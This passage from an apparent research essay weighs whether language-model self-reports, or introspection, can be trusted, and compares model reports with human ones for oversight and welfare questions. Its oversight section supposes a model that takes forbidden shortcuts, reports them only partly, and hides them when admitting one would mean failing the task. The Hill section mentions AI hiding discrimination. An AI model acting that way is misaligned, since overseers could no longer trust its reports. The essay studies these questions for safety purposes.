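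Some tests may require reports that no person could give. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in 2024 they were bad at counting the tokens in a short string. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that its author once considered this fairly damning, because the number of processing steps seems like one of the most basic things introspection should reveal. The author now thinks the task is hard because of the way models look back over earlier text. People would do no better if asked how many of their neurons had just fired.

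Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, go further and argue that models may introspect better than people. They reject five objections to machine introspection:

- The training data contain no direct route to self-knowledge.
- A model's knowledge is static, while mental states change.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, distorts its self-reports.
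- Models themselves deny having inner experience.
- Models only mimic language, without understanding it.

Cappelen and Dever's positive argument is that models' processing power and skill at finding patterns could give them better theories of how minds work than people have. Such theories might well make models' self-reports more accurate. But they would help a model judge any mind, including its own, so it could score well without knowing anything about itself that a capable observer didn't. The best evidence for Cappelen and Dever is that three newer models matched or beat people in *Worth the Weight*, but there was no observer control, so good inference could also explain the result.

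### The case for a fixed standard

If most people are bad at a task, a model can outrank most of them and still be unreliable. In Wu's experiment, 39 of 50 people reported none of their four swapped responses. Anyone who caught one ranked above 78% of the group despite missing the other three.

A percentile also compares a model with one person at a time, so it doesn't show the risk of relying on many copies of that model. Suppose five people each miss a problem 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). Five copies of one model could all miss it nearly 20% of the time, because they share the same weights and so tend to share blind spots. People share mistaken beliefs too, but colleagues are rarely as alike as copies of a model. Lederman and Mahowald found one such blind spot in Qwen, which tended to guess "apple" wrongly across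 many different injected concepts.

Models can also sound right without any access to their own states because, as Ackerman notes, they have learned from a substantial share of everything people have written. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, for example, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini described picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, which a human poet might do but Gemini had no way of doing.

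Two systems can also get the same score through different processes. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything in the way a person might. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* discusses a more realistic case, in which researchers trained models to make risky choices and the models then described themselves as risk-takers. The training may simply have strengthened an internal description such as "the assistant likes risks", which a model used both to choose and to describe itself. A model could predict Spider-Man's choices and his account of his values in the same way, without examining its own states.

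The process matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because it affects where the accuracy will hold. A model that reports its reasons by assuming its preferences match most people's will be accurate until its preferences become unusual. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* also warns that training a model for one introspective task may not give it a general ability, since different attention heads may extract different information. People's introspective abilities are also only partly correlated, but decades of experience with people give some idea of what to expect from someone who does well on one test.

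None of these arguments requires perfection. An overseer could set a fixed standard at 80% or 99%, so the fact that nobody scores 100% is not an objection to having one.

### The same dispute about algorithms

Philosophers have had a similar argument about algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold these systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge or a loan officer can give reasons, but the reasons may not match the process that led to the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations in terms of beliefs, desires and reasons are good enough to justify actions, and they would ask for something comparable from algorithms rather than an account of their internal workings. This argument is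 strongest when the alternative to an opaque algorithm is a person who is just as opaque and makes worse decisions.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people might apply a double standard because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people make decisions, as reported by Young (2022).

Other philosophers reply that the double standard is often justified. Engineers can inspect and redesign many algorithms, but nobody can do this with a brain. If transparency is worth having wherever it is reasonably easy to get, we should demand more of it from algorithms. People are also more responsible for what algorithms do because they design them. In 2018, for example, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave an automatic stability system the wrong angle and the system pushed the nose down. Preventing another crash meant finding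 out why the design relied on one sensor, and saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high would not explain that.

Singh and colleagues similarly argue that it is realistic to ask for evidence of introspection from inside a model, because researchers can observe everything it computes, whereas psychologists have to infer mental processes from behaviour. That seems reasonable for open-weight models, but it is harder to demand of outsiders studying commercial ones. Researchers who can record every number in a model may also still not understand it.

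In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people and AI may be equally transparent but argues that what remains hidden is more dangerous in AI. Human decision processes developed slowly in similar environments, so they are fairly stable, uniform and safe. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Some theorists fear that an AI might decide to turn the universe into paper clips, which no person would do, however bad at explaining herself. Hill also worries about less dramatic cases, such as an algorithm that finds new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

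Even someone who doubts the paper clip scenario could accept a milder version of Hill's argument. When a colleague gives a false reason for what she did, others can often guess the real one because they know roughly what motivates people. They have much less experience to draw on when guessing the real reason behind a model's false explanation.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness and trust depend less on transparency than on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. Such a justification may be what a patient wants from a medical recommendation, but it is less useful to an overseer who suspects that a model has another aim, because the model could justify a decision very well after making it for a different reason.

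### What does introspection require?

Under Comșa and Shanahan's deliberately light definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem fails this test, because it is much more plausible that the account imitates human writers.

They do count a second case as introspection, in which a model judges its own temperature (randomness) setting. When asked directly, Gemini usually denied having such a setting, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. But when it first wrote a sentence about elephants, it could sometimes judge correctly whether the setting was high or low from the sentence's style, which the temperature had affected. Comșa and Shanahan point out that, on some accounts, people also understand themselves by applying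 the theory they use for other people's behaviour to their own.

Lindsey considers this definition too weak because it includes conclusions that anyone could draw by reading the model's output. Lindsey would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states and treat other kinds of self-modelling as a separate subject. Song and colleagues object on practical grounds that if an outsider could reach the same answer by the same method, asking the model is no better than asking an external evaluator. Their definition, which is based on the amount of computation needed, doesn't require perfect reliability.

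Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, sets the strictest conditions. The first is a persistent subject, whose memories, beliefs and desires connect over time. Zakharova argues that current models lack one, and that feeding the chat history back into a model at each step isn't enough to provide it. Comșa and Shanahan try to reduce this problem by having the model write a sentence and judge it within a single response.

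Zakharova's second condition is that the subject can't be mistaken about whose state it is. A woman may wrongly think that she is hungry when she is really anxious, but she can't sensibly wonder, "Someone feels hungry, but is it me?" A model that judges temperature from a sentence could make this mistake, because another model might have written the sentence. Zakharova compares the model to a person who rereads her own muddled paragraph and concludes that she was anxious when she wrote it. She may be right, but she could have reached the same conclusion about a stranger by reading the stranger's paragraph.

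Finally, Zakharova thinks introspection must involve more than monitoring oneself and adjusting. A smart heating system tracks the temperature in each room, adjusts it and sends reports to its owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Defenders of a light definition can answer that a heating system has no mental states to monitor. Zakharova replies that the monitoring could work the same way whether or not the states are mental, so these defenders still haven't explained what makes it introspection.

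### Would people meet the strict definitions?

Much human self-knowledge would not count as introspection under these definitions. Donald, the participant in Hurlburt's research, recognised his frequent anger only from his own sampled reports, which anyone else could have read. Singh and colleagues also mention a theory that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, someone who asks whether she believes it will rain may look at the clouds.

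Singh and colleagues are open about testing only the strong claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states. But philosophers disagree about whether even people have that ability, so a model's failure to show it doesn't prove that the model falls short of the human standard.

Taken literally, Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, which is based on computing requirements, might exclude some of the best evidence of human introspection. Participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues reported the weights behind their choices more accurately than observers who saw the same choices. But an outsider could fit an equation to those choices, as the researchers did, probably using far less computing than a brain does. That outsider would get a perfect score, because accuracy is measured against the fitted weights. Song and colleagues could reply that a record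 of 100 choices is special knowledge of the situation, which their definition doesn't allow the outsider to have, or that it makes little sense to compare the computing done by a laptop and a brain.

People meet Zakharova's conditions more easily, but the conditions have little to do with accuracy. A man with severe alexithymia has a persistent self and never wonders whose feelings he has, yet he may misidentify most of them. A system that met none of the conditions could still report correctly every time. The conditions may be good criteria for using the word "introspection", but an overseer can't use them to judge how far to trust a report.

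### Claiming a human-like ability

Researchers can test a developer's claim that a model introspects as well as a person by finding the model's percentile among people who took a matching test. A fixed accuracy threshold can't test this claim because it doesn't compare the model with people. The claim should also name a specific ability so that researchers can check it, as in "reports the weights behind its choices more accurately than 60% of adults." The phrase "human-level introspection" covers abilities that are only partly correlated, including some that nobody can score.

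Whether ranking a model's accuracy against people's is enough depends on how introspection is defined. If inferring one's reasons from past behaviour can count, the ranking may be sufficient. If introspection requires privileged access, the model must also describe itself more accurately than a good observer could. Researchers should apply this fixed minimum to people too. Otherwise they might credit people with introspection for answers that they would dismiss as inference in a model.

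### Relying on reports for oversight

Suppose a model does a million tasks and takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of them. After each task, it reports whether it took one. It reports 80% of the shortcuts it took, and in 5% of the other tasks it reports a shortcut it didn't take.

| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a shortcut | 8,000 | 49,500 |
| Model reports none | 2,000 | 940,500 |

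An overseer who checks every reported shortcut has to examine 57,500 tasks, of which about 14% involve a real shortcut, and still misses 2,000 real shortcuts. These figures would be the same whether the model was more honest and accurate than 95% of people or only 5%. The error rate may be acceptable if a shortcut only makes a report untidy, but it probably isn't if a shortcut can delete a customer's records. The overseer therefore needs a fixed threshold, based on how much harm each kind of error does and what other checks are in place.

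Human scores matter when the choice is between a model and an employee. A model that reports 80% of its shortcuts may fall below the ideal threshold but still be better than staff who report 50%. The comparison should cover the whole system, though, including the risk that thousands of copies of the model will fail to report the same problem.

Models should also have to meet the threshold under realistic conditions. A model might report its shortcuts accurately in a test where nothing depends on the answer, but hide them when admitting to one would mean failing the task. Better introspection wouldn't fix this, because a model that deliberately hides a shortcut already knows it took one. As Song and colleagues argue, even accurate reports add little if an outside monitor catches the same shortcuts just as easily.

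### Treating reports as evidence about welfare

We already have good reason to think that people can feel pain, so when a woman says she is in pain, her report helps us find out what she feels. Zakharova points out that with models, the question is whether such reports are any evidence of a mental life at all.

A model's percentile rank against humans on introspective accuracy can't show whether it has feelings. A model could describe how much each factor influenced its choice of flat more accurately than 95% of people could describe their own choices, and still have no feelings. A low percentile wouldn't show that it had none, just as a man's high alexithymia score doesn't show that he can't suffer. An accuracy threshold can't settle the question for now either, because researchers have no agreed measure of feelings to score reports against, even for people.

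A more useful requirement is that the report depend on something inside the model. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that strong evidence of introspection would give us more reason to trust what a model says it feels. Another version of *Missing the Subject* cautions that light introspection has unclear implications for consciousness and other morally relevant states. Both points seem right, because a report unconnected to the model's states is no evidence about them, but a connected report might describe a state that involves no feeling. For example, Comșa and Shanahan presume that Gemini has no conscious experience when it correctly reports its sampling temperature.

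Training adds a further difficulty because developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to claim feelings or to deny them, though Cappelen and Dever may be right that it doesn't rule out introspection. Researchers could test whether a model's report tracks an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes with it, as in concept injection. If it did, they would still have to work out whether the state was anything like a feeling.
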